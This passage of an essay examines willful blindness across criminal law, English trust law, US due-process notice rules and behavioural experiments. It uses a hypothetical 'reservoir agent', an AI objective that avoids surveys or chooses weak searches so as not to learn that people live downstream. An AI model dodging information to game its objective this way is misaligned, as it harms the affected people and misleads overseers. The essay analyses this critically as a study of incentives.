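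The court also relied on the Model Penal Code, a set of draft criminal laws that many states have used as a guide. Under a rule proposed in 1962, a person counts as knowing a fact if they are aware of a "high probability" that it is true, unless they actually believe that it is false. The drafters limited this rule to existing facts and excluded the results of a defendant's conduct, so it would cover the existence of the settlement downstream but not the harm that *Divert* would do there. Simons (2022) notes in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* that courts haven't extended willful blindness to results either, though the idea of "extreme indifference" in homicide law serves a similar purpose. That idea could apply to an arsonist who turns off a video feed to avoid learning that someone in the house is likely to die.

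Four of the thirteen judges in *Jewell* dissented. Anthony Kennedy, who wrote for them, thought the jury needed to hear both parts of the Model Penal Code's rule. Without the first part, a child who decided to carry home a gift-wrapped package from Mexico without learning what was inside would have the required "conscious purpose". Without the second, jurors who thought a reasonable person would have searched the car might convict someone who honestly believed it contained no drugs. Kennedy also objected to using a law that required knowledge to convict anyone who was truly ignorant. The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both safeguards he wanted.

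The exception for people who believe the fact is false could, oddly, treat two people with the same level of suspicion differently. Simons imagines Jen and Ken, who each think there is a 40 percent chance that a package contains drugs and deliberately don't check. Jen also believes that it doesn't contain drugs, while Ken has no belief either way. If 40 percent were enough for willful blindness, the exception would protect Jen but not Ken. The exception would similarly favour an agent that acts on its single best guess about the world over one that keeps track of its doubts.

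### The fryer and the uninformed lawyer

*Global-Tech* applied the doctrine to a civil patent dispute. The French company SEB invented a deep fryer whose outside stays cool, and patented it in the United States in 1991. In 1997 Sunbeam, an American competitor, asked the Hong Kong manufacturer Pentalpha to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Because SEB had made that fryer for a foreign market, it carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it was a copy. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent, and wrote a letter saying the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

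SEB eventually sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and other retailers to infringe the patent. The Supreme Court held that this kind of liability requires knowledge that the retailers' sales infringe a patent. Pentalpha said it hadn't known about SEB's patent until April 1998, when Sunbeam told it about an earlier lawsuit. A lower court had ruled against Pentalpha for deliberately disregarding a known risk that SEB had a patent. The U.S. Supreme Court found that test too weak and set two requirements for willful blindness:

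1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

Willful blindness differs from recklessness and negligence. A reckless person knows of a "substantial and unjustified" risk and goes ahead anyway. A negligent person should have known of the risk but didn't. A willfully blind person can almost be said to have known.

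Pentalpha still lost under the stricter test. Its chief executive, John Sham, held many American patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lacked American patent markings. The Court couldn't see why he would not tell his own lawyer about the copying, except to be able to deny knowledge later. When asked whether knowing about the copying would have helped the lawyer, Sham replied only that patent searches weren't easy.

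Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, dissented again. He thought the Court was changing a legal requirement by analogy, since a person can believe that infringement is highly probable and still conclude that there isn't any. He also argued that even if willful blindness is as blameworthy as knowledge, blame matters only where the law aims to punish people as they deserve, and patent law exists to promote useful invention. The majority answered that protecting people who deliberately stay ignorant of patents does not promote invention.

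Kennedy also argued that the Court didn't need the doctrine. He said that knowledge doesn't require certainty, and that a jury could infer from Pentalpha's behaviour that it knew. This is a good reply where the evidence is strong, as it was here, but relying on inference would do less to deter a defendant who was careful to remain genuinely unsure.

### The reservoir agent at a probability of 1/2

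The reservoir agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance that 50 people live downstream, and it declines a free survey. It would probably meet neither requirement in *Global-Tech*.

Courts rarely tell juries what "high probability" means. Simons thinks the drafters of the Model Penal Code almost certainly meant more than 50 percent, and perhaps considerably more. If so, a probability of exactly 1/2 is too low. *Global-Tech* also seems to require active steps to avoid learning about the settlement, and the agent has only left a survey undone. If the agent instead gave up 100 units of the town's welfare to stop an automatic survey, it would meet that requirement but still not the one for high probability.

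Like a known-only objective, the test also doesn't depend on how much harm is at stake. A recklessness standard is better here because it depends on whether the risk was justifiable. At a probability of 1/2, the people downstream lose 750 units in expectation if the town diverts the water, and the town gains only 400 compared with sharing. That is hard to justify, especially when a free survey could show whether the loss would happen.

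English law, as two leading scholars described it in the mid-twentieth century, might also cover the agent. Glanville Williams wrote that anyone whose suspicion is aroused, and who deliberately doesn't enquire because they want to remain ignorant, "is deemed to have knowledge". J. Ll. J. Edwards traced the same principle through almost a century of English cases. An end-read agent at 1/2 has a suspicion, and it refuses the survey because the answer could lower its score. But in a passage that both *Jewell* and *Global-Tech* quote, Williams said courts should limit the rule to cases where one could almost say that the defendant actually knew, and an even chance hardly meets that standard. Simons reports that in Canada, Christopher Sherrin argued in 2014 that courts should replace willful blindness with recklessness.

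A "should have known" standard goes further and treats people as knowing what a reasonable person in their position would have known, even if they suspected nothing. A reasonable manager would presumably accept a free survey before cutting off a river. They might also know that population records often miss people around dams, and so might think of a possible settlement that the agent never considered.

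The table shows which standards would cover the reservoir agent in five situations. The entries are the author's own application of each standard, with "high probability" taken to mean more than 1/2.

| Situation | Model Penal Code | *Global-Tech* | Older English rule | Recklessness | "Should have known" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability 1/2, declines a free survey | No | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
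| Probability 1/2, pays to stop a survey | No | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Probability 0.89, declines a free survey | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probability 0.89, pays to stop a survey | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has never thought of a settlement | No | No | No | No | If a reasonable manager would have |

The Model Penal Code covers the agent that merely declines a survey at 0.89 because its definition of knowledge doesn't require any avoidance.

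The standards on the right leave less room for strategic ignorance, but they also punish people who did not avoid knowledge on purpose. For this reason, American courts tell juries not to convict anyone of a knowledge offence for being careless or foolish. Kennedy noted in *Jewell* that some courts had imputed knowledge to people who had only failed in a duty to inform themselves, mostly in cases about regulatory offences. Trust law has its own rules about what counts as notice of a beneficiary.

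### When failing to ask is enough

American appeals courts disagree about whether someone can be willfully blind merely by not asking questions. In an unpublished decision, the Ninth Circuit (2016) held that a jury could reasonably treat a man's failure to ask about cargo as deliberate ignorance. Strangers had offered him $200 to unload the unidentified cargo from a boat. He rode in a van for hours to a deserted beach at midnight, while people in the van talked audibly about unloading marijuana.

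The Seventh Circuit was more cautious in *United States v. Macias* (2015). Macias was paid to move money from the United States to Mexico, and said he didn't know it came from drug sales. The court reversed his conviction for conspiring to distribute cocaine because the trial judge should not have given the jury an instruction on willful blindness (an "ostrich instruction"). As Simons explains, the court reasoned that Macias had no need to know where the money came from. But it accepted that not asking can sometimes be so unnatural that it amounts to evasion.

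In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit applied that exception in *United States v. Carrie Musselman*. Musselman, a chiropractor, owned a medical practice that treated pain with a device stuck to the patient's ear. Staff attached it in five to ten minutes, and it fell off after about a week. The practice billed Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, under a code for surgically implanted devices. Each device cost the practice $500 or less, and Medicare paid about $6,500 for it on average. Six employees told Musselman they were concerned about the code.

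Unlike the agent that refuses a survey, Musselman asked the manufacturer whether the code was fraudulent. The manufacturer sent her to a consultant who worked for his own company, and the consultant said the code was correct. When an employee later gave Musselman research on the question, she threw it away. A jury convicted her of healthcare fraud and five counts of wire fraud, and she received a 20-month sentence.

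Musselman argued on appeal that someone who asks questions isn't burying her head in the sand. The court replied that defendants can't protect themselves by taking steps that are "obviously not going to produce real answers". She could have asked Medicare or an independent expert, and a consulting firm had already warned her not to rely on vendors. As the owner, she also had a heightened obligation to investigate. The court contrasted her with a defendant in an earlier case who had made several genuine attempts to learn the age of someone he was talking to online and had no other way to find out.

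This reasoning would apply well to an end-read agent that chooses to survey only a fifth of the valley because finding no one would lower the settlement's probability from 0.91 to 0.89. The agent has looked, but it chose a search that was likely to miss the settlement. *Musselman* gives weaker support for a general duty to look. The trial judge called the decision to give the instruction "a close call", and the appeals court largely deferred to him. The appeals court also said that defendants don't have to investigate every possibility.

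Simons finds that appeals courts often identify errors in these instructions but almost never reverse convictions because of them. The Fifth Circuit (2025), for example, upheld the conviction of a physician's assistant who had billed Medicare for unapproved injections of amniotic fluid. One judge thought it at least debatable whether the trial court should have given the instruction, but agreed that any error was harmless. Simons concludes that the doctrine is justifiable in principle but so inconsistent in practice that courts should either narrow it considerably or suspend it until research shows that juries can apply it fairly.

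### When knowledge is not enough for liability

Another way to remove the reward for ignorance is to stop making liability depend on knowledge. The Supreme Court moved in this direction for internet providers in March 2026. Cox Communications had kept serving customers it knew were infringing copyright, and a jury had awarded the music industry a billion dollars. The Court held that knowingly serving these customers was not enough to make Cox liable (Crouch, 2026, *Knowledge Isn't Enough*). According to Stanford's summary of *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a provider is now liable only if it induces infringement or offers a service tailored to it.

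Cox therefore has less reason to avoid reading complaints about its customers, since reading them won't by itself make it liable. But copyright owners get less protection from complaining. Similarly, a fixed index removes the reservoir agent's reason to refuse the survey but doesn't help the people downstream. The *Cox* ruling doesn't change the patent rule in *Global-Tech*. Crouch notes that patent law has a specific statutory framework for contributory infringement, which copyright law lacks.

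### Whether the willfully blind are as culpable as those who know

The main argument for imputing knowledge is that willfully blind people are as culpable as those who know. Simons explains why this isn't obvious. Suppose one courier is almost certain that a package contains drugs and another thinks the chance is 20 percent. If they are otherwise alike, the first is more culpable because she goes ahead despite a much greater risk of doing wrong. A willfully blind courier is less certain than one who knows, so she is equally culpable only if something else adds to her culpability. Simons proposes that a bad motive for not checking can do this.

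Simons reports that Gideon Yaffe similarly argues that failing to enquire sometimes shows as much disregard for other people as knowingly committing the crime. But some people have good reasons not to check. Deborah Hellman gives the example of a lawyer whose professional obligations lead her not to investigate her doubts about a client's planned testimony. In his *Global-Tech* dissent, Kennedy said it wasn't obvious that a lawyer who avoids learning that her client is lying is as culpable as one who knowingly arranges perjury. He cited David Luban's *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) for the possibility that culpability depends on why a person remains blind.

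Alexander Sarch tries to keep the equal-culpability argument by narrowing the doctrine. In his version, a person who suspects the truth is willfully blind only if they breached a duty to inform themselves before acting. Hellman's lawyer would then not count as willfully blind if she had no duty to investigate. Sarch recognises that a failure to investigate can be wrong but nearly justified. For example, a drug company might skip a study of risks to a few patients because the delay would deprive many others of immediate benefits. Even if this is wrong, it isn't as bad as selling the drug while knowing that those few patients will suffer severe harm.

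Douglas Husak and Craig Callender proposed a different compromise in 1994. They define willful ignorance as having good reason to suspect something, failing to take quick, reliable and ordinary steps to check it, and wanting to remain ignorant to avoid blame. They think willfully ignorant people are sometimes less culpable than those who know, and sometimes more. In their view, the law should require people to take reasonable steps to learn the facts, but punish the willfully ignorant less than those who know.

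A defender of equal punishment could reply that a lower penalty for willful blindness would still give the driver in the courier example a reason not to look, since looking would turn a short sentence into a long one. That argument is about deterrence rather than what the driver deserves. On culpability, Husak and Callender have the better case, because people's reasons for not looking vary too much to justify equal punishment in every case. Most courts don't require proof of a bad reason. In the Ninth Circuit, for example, the government need not show that a defendant was trying to create a defence.

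One test of equal culpability is whether the person would have gone ahead even with full knowledge. In the reservoir case, a manager with an end-read objective would share the water if she knew about the settlement, so the test makes her less culpable than a manager who would divert it regardless. That is a strange result, since she refuses the survey precisely because it might lead her to share. Her willingness to share when informed reduces her culpability somewhat, but less than it would if she weren't using her ignorance to avoid sharing.

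### Blame for becoming ignorant

A person can also make themselves ignorant long before they do any harm. The philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier act a *benighting act* and the later one an *unwitting wrongful act*. Goodrich (2023), in *In Defense of Moderation*, gives the example of Anne, a lifeguard who leaves a training session ten minutes early to smoke, knowing she might miss something important. She misses the special procedure for resuscitating infants. Later, she pulls a drowning infant from a pool and performs the standard procedure, and the infant dies, though the special procedure would have worked.

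Everyone in this debate blames Anne for leaving early, but they disagree about whether she is to blame for the failed rescue. Those Goodrich calls liberals, including Smith, don't blame her for it at all. Conservatives think she is fully culpable, and moderates think she is culpable to some degree.

Smith argues that people are culpable for a wrong act only if it arises from bad desires or aversions. When Anne tries to resuscitate the infant, she wants to save its life. A moderate could reply that her earlier carelessness led to the failure, so the badness of that carelessness carries over to the attempt. But many earlier motives contribute to any act, and the moderate would have to explain why only some of them count.

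Goodrich defends the moderate view by changing the order of explanation. On this account, doing something wrong is enough to make a person culpable unless they have an excuse, and the quality of their motives determines whether they have one. Goodrich compares this to a match, which lights because it is struck, but only if there is enough oxygen. Likewise, an act's wrongness can explain a person's culpability even if no bad motive produced the act, as long as nothing excuses it. Moderates then don't have to show that Anne's earlier motive caused the failed rescue in the right way, but they still have to explain why her good intentions at the pool don't excuse her completely.

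Most willfully blind people aren't in Anne's position, because they still have their suspicions when they act. Jewell suspected as he drove that the car contained something illegal, so even a liberal could blame him for driving on. The distinction matters more when the earlier act removes the suspicion too. Suppose a reservoir manager surveys the valley, finds the settlement, shreds the report and eventually forgets it. Years later, she diverts the water without suspecting that anyone lives downstream.

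Simons counts destroying documents as an affirmative step to avoid knowledge. However, the manager no longer believes a settlement is probable when she diverts the water, so she does not meet the first requirement of *Global-Tech*. The law is also unclear about when a forgotten fact still counts as known. Simons thinks a driver who put a loaded gun in his briefcase a few minutes ago is knowingly carrying it even if he isn't thinking about it, but presumably not if he loaded it a year ago and forgot.

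On Smith's view, the manager is to blame for shredding the report but not for diverting the water. This is less lenient than it sounds, because the manager knew when she shredded the report that 50 people lived downstream, whereas Anne only risked missing something useful. If the manager shredded it so that she could later divert the water with a clear conscience, her motive was already as bad as that of someone who diverts it knowingly.

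## What trustees owe to beneficiaries they do not know about

Suppose the reservoir manager were a trustee under English law, and the people downstream were entitled to part of a fund she managed. She would still have to pay them if she shredded the report and forgot about them, but the law might protect her if she had never heard of them. Trust law therefore contains something close to a known-only objective, along with rules about searching, forgetting and compensation.

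In a trust, a *trustee* holds property for other people, the trust's *beneficiaries*. If a trust divides money among all of someone's grandchildren, a grandchild the trustee does not know about is as entitled to a share as the others. According to the law firm Simcocks, in *An Unknown Known?* (2012), a trustee who overlooks a beneficiary is in principle liable to compensate them. Trustees therefore have duties to everyone entitled, but the law limits their liability according to what they had *notice* of.

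People have *actual notice* of a fact if someone has given them the information, even if they never read the document that contained it. They have *constructive notice* of a fact if they would have learned it by making reasonable inquiries. Section 199 of the *Law of Property Act 1925* applies similar ideas to buyers of property. Someone else's claim can bind a buyer who knew about it or would have discovered it through reasonable inquiries. What the buyer's solicitor learned, or should have learned, during the purchase also counts.

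### Advertising for unknown claimants

Section 27 of the *Trustee Act 1925* gives trustees in England and Wales a way to distribute property when there may be claimants they don't know about:

1. The trustees advertise their plan in the *Gazette*, an official journal, and ask anyone with a claim to send details. If the property includes land, they also advertise in a newspaper that circulates in the area. Special cases may require further notices, including abroad.
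2. They wait until the deadline in the advertisement, which must be at least two months away.
3. They distribute the property among the people whose claims they have notice of, whether or not those people answered the advertisement.

The trustees are then not liable to anyone whose claim they had no notice of when they distributed the property. They must still make the searches that a prospective buyer of the property would be advised to make.

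In *AON Pension Trustees Ltd v MCP Pension Trustees Ltd* (2010), Lord Justice Elias explained in the Court of Appeal that without such a procedure, trustees would be unwilling to distribute property in case new claimants emerged later. Pension schemes that are closing still use it. In October 2025, for example, the trustees of a London company's staff pension fund advertised in the *Gazette* for former employees who might have a claim.

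If the trustees follow the procedure and miss someone, that person bears the loss at first but keeps the right to follow the property into the hands of whoever received it. Suppose a trustee has £120,000 for four grandchildren but knows of only three, and pays them £40,000 each. The fourth should have had £30,000 and can seek £10,000 from each of the others. If one of them bought a car with the money, the right extends to the car, but not once someone else has bought it. If the grandchild spent the money on a holiday, there may be nothing left to follow.

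This remedy works best when the people who were overpaid gained as much as the omitted person lost. But in the reservoir case, diverting the water makes the people downstream lose 1,500 units and leaves the town only 400 units better off than sharing would. The townspeople couldn't make up for the loss even if they gave back everything they had gained.

Trustees also have less reason than the reservoir agent to stay ignorant. Professional trustees are usually paid for their work but have no share in what they distribute, so finding a fourth grandchild takes effort but otherwise hardly affects them. An end-read agent's score, by contrast, depends directly on whom it finds.

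### The forgotten pension scheme members

Elias gave his explanation in a case about a trustee that had forgotten people it once knew about. MCP was the trustee of a pension scheme for employees of the Maxwell group, and AON kept the scheme's records for part of the 1990s. By 1996, the scheme had taken in 32 people from another company's plan, along with the assets to pay for their pensions. MCP alleged that AON then wrongly recorded them as members of a different scheme.

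When MCP wound up the scheme, it secured pensions for every member it knew of and spent an apparent surplus of £2.67 million on increasing their benefits. It also advertised extensively under section 27. Three people it hadn't known about came forward, but 32 others it had overlooked did not. According to the agreed facts in the High Court case *MCP Pensions Trustees Ltd v AON Pension Trustees Ltd* (2009), 17 of the 32 needed no provision. MCP had bought insurance against overlooking beneficiaries, and the policy paid £868,472 to the other 15. By the time of the appeal, the insurance had paid more than £1 million to about 19 people.

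The insurers then had MCP, the trustee, sue AON, the company that had kept its records, for negligence. AON replied that section 27 had protected MCP all along, so MCP had never owed the forgotten members anything and AON couldn't be responsible for the payments. MCP was then in the odd position of arguing that it had been liable.

The courts had to decide only whether section 27 protected the trustee. For that purpose, everyone assumed that the 32 people had joined the scheme and that MCP had known this at the time. They also accepted that MCP had forgotten them and acted honestly.

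AON argued that notice is the same as knowledge. Section 27 refers to claims of which the trustees have no notice "at the time of conveyance or distribution", and MCP no longer knew about these members by then. AON also relied on a 1987 judgment in which Sir Robert Megarry said that people shouldn't count as knowing something they have genuinely forgotten. AON added that few trustees would benefit from its reading, because they would have to prove that they had forgotten.

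The Court of Appeal rejected all of this. Elias held that notice and knowledge are different, and that once trustees have received actual notice, it generally lasts even if they forget. He gave several reasons:

- Megarry was deciding whether to impose a trustee's duties on someone in the first place. MCP already had those duties and could not escape them by forgetting that it owed them.
- The purpose of section 27 is to protect trustees from people they couldn't reasonably be expected to know about. It can do this without protecting trustees who forget.
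- It would be "astonishing" if Parliament had put forgetful trustees ahead of innocent beneficiaries. Making forgetfulness hard to prove would reduce the number of cases in which this happened but wouldn't justify any of them.

The second reason seems the strongest. The 32 members could not have prevented the trustee's mistake, while MCP could have kept better records or checked AON's. The ruling isn't necessarily harsh on honest trustees, because another part of the Act lets a court excuse those who acted reasonably and "ought fairly to be excused". But if it does, some of the loss may again fall on the forgotten beneficiaries.

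In the shredded survey example, this rule applies even though the manager has forgotten the survey. Willful blindness would not apply, because it requires a suspicion that the manager no longer has. Elias made a similar point about constructive notice. If forgetting had cancelled MCP's actual notice, he couldn't see what would have prompted it to make inquiries when it distributed the money.

He therefore left open how far constructive notice extends under section 27. The parties agreed that it covers trustees who willfully shut their eyes to the obvious, or willfully and recklessly fail to make inquiries that an honest and reasonable person would make. They disagreed about trustees who know of circumstances that would merely put such a person on inquiry. Lady Justice Arden compared trustees to liquidators, who wind up companies and pay their creditors. A liquidator can be personally liable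 for missing a claim that properly inspecting the company's records and making all appropriate inquiries would have revealed.

Under the court's rule, trustees must take a beneficiary into account once they have notice of that person, and forgetting does not end the duty. Like permanent records, the rule removes the incentive to forget beneficiaries but gives an end-read agent more reason never to learn of them. Destroying records could still be useful, because without them it may be hard to prove that the trustee ever had notice. Simcocks advises trustees to examine their records carefully before a distribution and to consider how long they keep documents. The solicitor Alan Fowler, commenting on the High Court's ruling, warned trustees not to rely too much on advertisements and stressed the importance of good records and insurance.

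### Telling people before a court ends their claims

American courts have dealt with the related question of how hard someone must try to reach people before a court cuts off their rights. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to take people's property without "due process of law", which includes notice and a chance to be heard.

The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co* (1950). A New York bank had pooled 113 small trusts into a fund of nearly $3 million and asked a court to approve its accounts. Approval would end the beneficiaries' right to sue the bank for mismanaging the fund during the period the accounts covered. The bank announced the proceeding only in a local newspaper, once a week for four weeks, without naming any beneficiaries. The court had appointed Kenneth Mullane to represent people with an interest in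 the fund's income, and he objected.

The Supreme Court ruled that the bank had to write to the beneficiaries whose names and addresses it had. The bank already sent them their income, so adding a letter would have cost little. A newspaper notice would probably never reach the people whom the bank could not identify or locate with due diligence, but it was enough for them because no other method was much more likely to work. The Court described the bank's method as little more than a "feint". Someone who lived outside the newspaper's normal area was especially unlikely to see the notice. The people downstream would have the same problem if the reservoir agent advertised in the town's paper.

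The Court asked whether the sender had used a method that someone "desirous of actually informing the absentee might reasonably adopt". This standard is useful for judging an agent that would prefer not to find people, because it compares the agent's efforts with those of someone who wants to reach them.

The Court accepted that some letters would not arrive, partly because the beneficiaries had the same interest in the bank's honesty, so a successful objection by one would benefit them all. That reasoning doesn't apply to the forgotten members in the *MCP* case, because the trustee had used the apparent surplus to increase other members' pensions. It also doesn't apply to the people downstream, who lose their water when the town takes it.

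*Mullane* also excused the bank from writing to people it could have discovered by investigating, if they wouldn't come to its attention in the ordinary course of business. The US Supreme Court required more in *Tulsa Professional Collection Services, Inc. v. Joanne Pope* (1988). H. Everett Pope died in 1979 after a long hospital stay in Tulsa, Oklahoma. His widow, who was settling his estate, published a notice in a legal newspaper that gave his creditors two months to file claims. A company that collected debts for the hospital missed the deadline, and the Oklahoma courts held that it had lost its claim.

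The Supreme Court held that creditors whom the widow knew about, or could reasonably have identified, were entitled to notice by mail or an equally reliable method. She had to make "reasonably diligent efforts" to find them, but she didn't have to write to everyone who might conceivably have a claim. The Court observed that the person settling an estate often stands to inherit from it, and so may be reluctant to remind creditors of a deadline. It sent the case back to Oklahoma to determine whether she knew of the unpaid bill or could reasonably have found out. She knew her husband had been in the hospital, but this didn't prove she knew he still owed it money.

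The three rules treat people differently according to how easily the trustee, bank or executor could find them:

| Rule | People already known | People a reasonable search would find | People a reasonable search would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 27 | Trustees must honour their claims | Not fully settled, but trustees must make a buyer's usual searches | Trustees aren't liable, but these people can follow the property |
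| *Mullane* | The bank must write to them if it has their addresses | A newspaper notice can be enough if ordinary business wouldn't reveal them | A newspaper notice is enough |
| *Pope* | The executor must notify them by mail or an equally reliable method | The executor must look for them and notify them in the same way | A newspaper notice is enough |

The duty in *Pope* depends on the state's involvement. An Oklahoma court had appointed the widow and ordered her to publish the notice that started the two-month period. If a deadline runs without any such proceedings, the Constitution generally doesn't require anyone to warn the people whose claims it will end. Chief Justice Rehnquist, in his dissent, thought the difference trivial because, as he correctly noted, either kind of deadline has the same effect on the person who loses a claim. The distinction might also let a state avoid the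 duty by redesigning its deadlines instead of finding more creditors.

### The edge of a reasonable search

A duty to search gives an end-read agent a reason to search but no reason to find anyone. Suppose the law treats the reservoir agent as having notice of everyone who exists unless it first completes an approved search. If it doesn't search, its best option is to share the water, which scores 600. If it searches and finds the settlement, it also shares and scores 600. If it searches and finds nobody, only the townspeople count, so it diverts the water and scores 1,000.

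The table shows the value of free searches of different quality when the settlement has a 1/2 chance of existing. As before, these calculations are the author's own.

| Chance that the search finds the settlement if it exists | Value to the end-read agent | Value to an all-affected agent | Chance that the end-read agent harms people downstream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +400 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | +300 | 0 | 25% |
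| 0.8 | +240 | +90 | 10% |
| 1 | +200 | +200 | 0% |

The end-read agent now has a reason to search, but it prefers the least effective search that satisfies the law, and it has a reason to stop as soon as it has done enough. Suppose it runs the search with a 0.8 chance of success and finds nobody. The probability that the settlement exists is then 1/6. A further free survey that would show for certain whether it exists is worth about +183 to an all-affected agent and −67 to the end-read agent.

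A strict standard of search therefore protects the people affected much better than a weak one, but the standard can depend on information that the searcher controls. In bankruptcy cases, the Fifth Circuit considers a claim reasonably ascertainable only if the debtor already has specific information that suggests both the claim and who holds it. The Court of Appeals of Washington (2006) said that debtors must search their own books and records diligently but may not have to look further, though it allowed for exceptions. These rules limit the cost of searches, but they also mean that a business with poor records may have fewer people to notify.

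The Supreme Court considered this kind of incentive in *Jones v. Flowers* (2006). Gary Jones had moved out of his house in Arkansas, and nobody had paid the property taxes. The state sent two certified letters, which required a signature, to the house, and the post office returned both as unclaimed. The state then sold the house, which was worth $80,000, for about $21,000.

The Court held that once the state learned that its letters hadn't been delivered, it had to take further reasonable steps if any were practicable. It could have sent a letter by ordinary mail or posted a notice on the door, though it didn't have to search the phone book. The federal government's lawyer objected that this would encourage states to choose delivery methods that don't let them find out when a letter has failed to arrive. The Court rejected the objection, reasoning that states that use certified mail are protected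 against false claims that they gave no notice, but in return must accept that they will learn when delivery fails.

The worry remains plausible. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Jones v. Flowers* (2006) noted that most states already met the Court's standard, and that the others might now have an incentive to cut back their procedures. A state that switched to ordinary mail might learn less about whether its letters arrived, but homeowners wouldn't always be worse off. The Court thought an ordinary letter might have had a better chance of reaching Jones, because the carrier could have left it at the house without a signature.

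## Experiments on people and AI models that can choose not to know

The federal government's lawyer in *Jones v. Flowers* assumed that officials would rather not know a letter was undelivered if knowing meant more work. Economists have tested a similar assumption on ordinary people since the 2000s, using small sums of money. Researchers have recently begun to test it on AI models.

### The hidden-information game

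Most of the experiments on people use a game from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). One player, the dictator, chooses between two options that set the payments for the dictator and an anonymous partner. Option A always pays the dictator $6, and option B always pays $5. The partner's payment depends on which of two equally likely situations the pair is in.

| Dictator's choice | Interests conflict: dictator / partner | Interests align: dictator / partner |
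| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

In one version, dictators knew that their interests conflicted with their partner's. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 74 percent chose B, giving up $1 so that their partner would get $4 more. In the hidden-information version, dictators knew both sets of payments but not which applied, and could find out for free by clicking a button. Forty-four percent didn't click, and 86 percent of those chose A, accepting an even chance that their partner would get only $1. Among dictators who clicked and found a conflict, only 25 percent chose A.

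A dictator with a steady concern for the partner's money should click. If a dictator values each of the partner's dollars at *w* of their own dollars, they will choose B in a conflict when *w* is above 1/4. By the author's calculation, the click is then worth 2*w* − 0.5 dollars to them, which is positive for any *w* above 1/4. Good's theorem also implies that they should click, since the information is free and the payments don't depend on who knows what. Spiekermann therefore rejects theories on which dictators care only about the final division of the money.

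Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people choose fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann and Weiss suggested in 2013 that some people may sincerely believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. This belief is close to a threshold in a known-only objective. A dictator who wants money now, but expects to feel bound to choose B after discovering a conflict, would get an average of $5.50 from clicking and $6 from not clicking. The reservoir agent with a moving index similarly refuses its survey because it foresees that its informed successor will share.

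In the game, though, the dictator always knows that the partner exists, and only the effect on the partner is hidden. The results are evidence about avoiding knowledge of harm, but less direct evidence about avoiding knowledge that other people exist.

### How often people avoid looking

The finding has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, reported in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in 22 studies. Forty percent of participants avoided information they could easily have obtained, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when experimenters provided the information.

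Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, reviewed 14 studies that used the original game and found that between 16 and 73 percent of participants stayed ignorant, depending on the study, and 45 percent did overall. People look more often when the information is cheap or being fair costs them less, and less often under time pressure. Some experiments, including one with a Norwegian sample, found no effect, and in pilot studies small changes in wording have altered the results considerably.

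People are more likely to look if they hear that most others did. In *I Didn't Know Either* (Hua, 2025), participants learned that 10, 30 or 70 percent of people in an earlier experiment had avoided the information, and they looked more often when most had looked. The partner's identity seems to matter less to whether people look. In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, an experiment on American partisans, about two-thirds of participants avoided the information whether or not their partner supported the same party. But the chance to stay ignorant raised selfish choices by about 32 points towards partners from the same party, compared with about 21 points towards opponents, so sharing a party gave partners little protection from a dictator who didn't look.

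Outside the laboratory, *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* found that avoiding information about farming practices led people to eat more intensively farmed meat at university canteens. People who preferred to avoid the information responded especially strongly when they received it, but the response disappeared within two weeks.

### Excuses, laziness and selection

People might avoid the button because they want an excuse to be selfish, because they are lazy or confused, or because they have decided to take the $6 regardless. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, Vu and Leib describe how they tried to separate these motives by comparing people who chose to look with people who received the information automatically. Those who chose to look were 7 percentage points more likely to be altruistic. If laziness and confusion were the only reasons for not looking,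 the two groups should have behaved alike.

Selection could produce the same gap. Selfish people have little use for the information, so they may skip it, and the people who click the button would then be more generous on average. But if selection were the whole explanation, overall altruism wouldn't fall, because the people who skipped the information would have chosen selfishly anyway.

In Vu and Leib's data, 55 percent of people chose altruistically when everyone had the information. When people could avoid it, 60 percent looked, and 64 percent of those chose altruistically, which is about 38 percent of all participants. If looking doesn't itself change people, the remaining 17 points of the original 55 come from the 40 percent who didn't look, so about two in five of them would have been altruistic if told. This rough estimate falls between the 55 percent expected if people avoided the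 information only out of laziness and the almost zero expected if everyone who would act altruistically chose to look.

The evidence therefore counts against laziness alone or selection alone as the explanation, but not against a mixture of the two. Selfish people who didn't need the information, together with lazy people who would have been generous if told, could produce both the 7-point gap and the fall in altruism without anyone seeking an excuse. Vu and Leib conclude only that the wish for an excuse is part of the explanation.

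The size of the fall is also uncertain. Vu and Leib report that altruism dropped to 39 percent, which is close to the 38 percent who looked and then chose altruistically. But two-fifths of the people who didn't look also chose the option that helped their partner, whether or not they meant to. Counting them would bring the total to about 54 percent, so the 39 percent figure may be a better measure of informed altruism than of what partners lost.

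*Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2021) avoids this problem by counting every choice made when interests conflicted, whether or not the person was informed. In three online studies, about a third of people chose selfishly when they had the information, and between 53 and 59 percent did so when they could avoid it, which cost their partners money.

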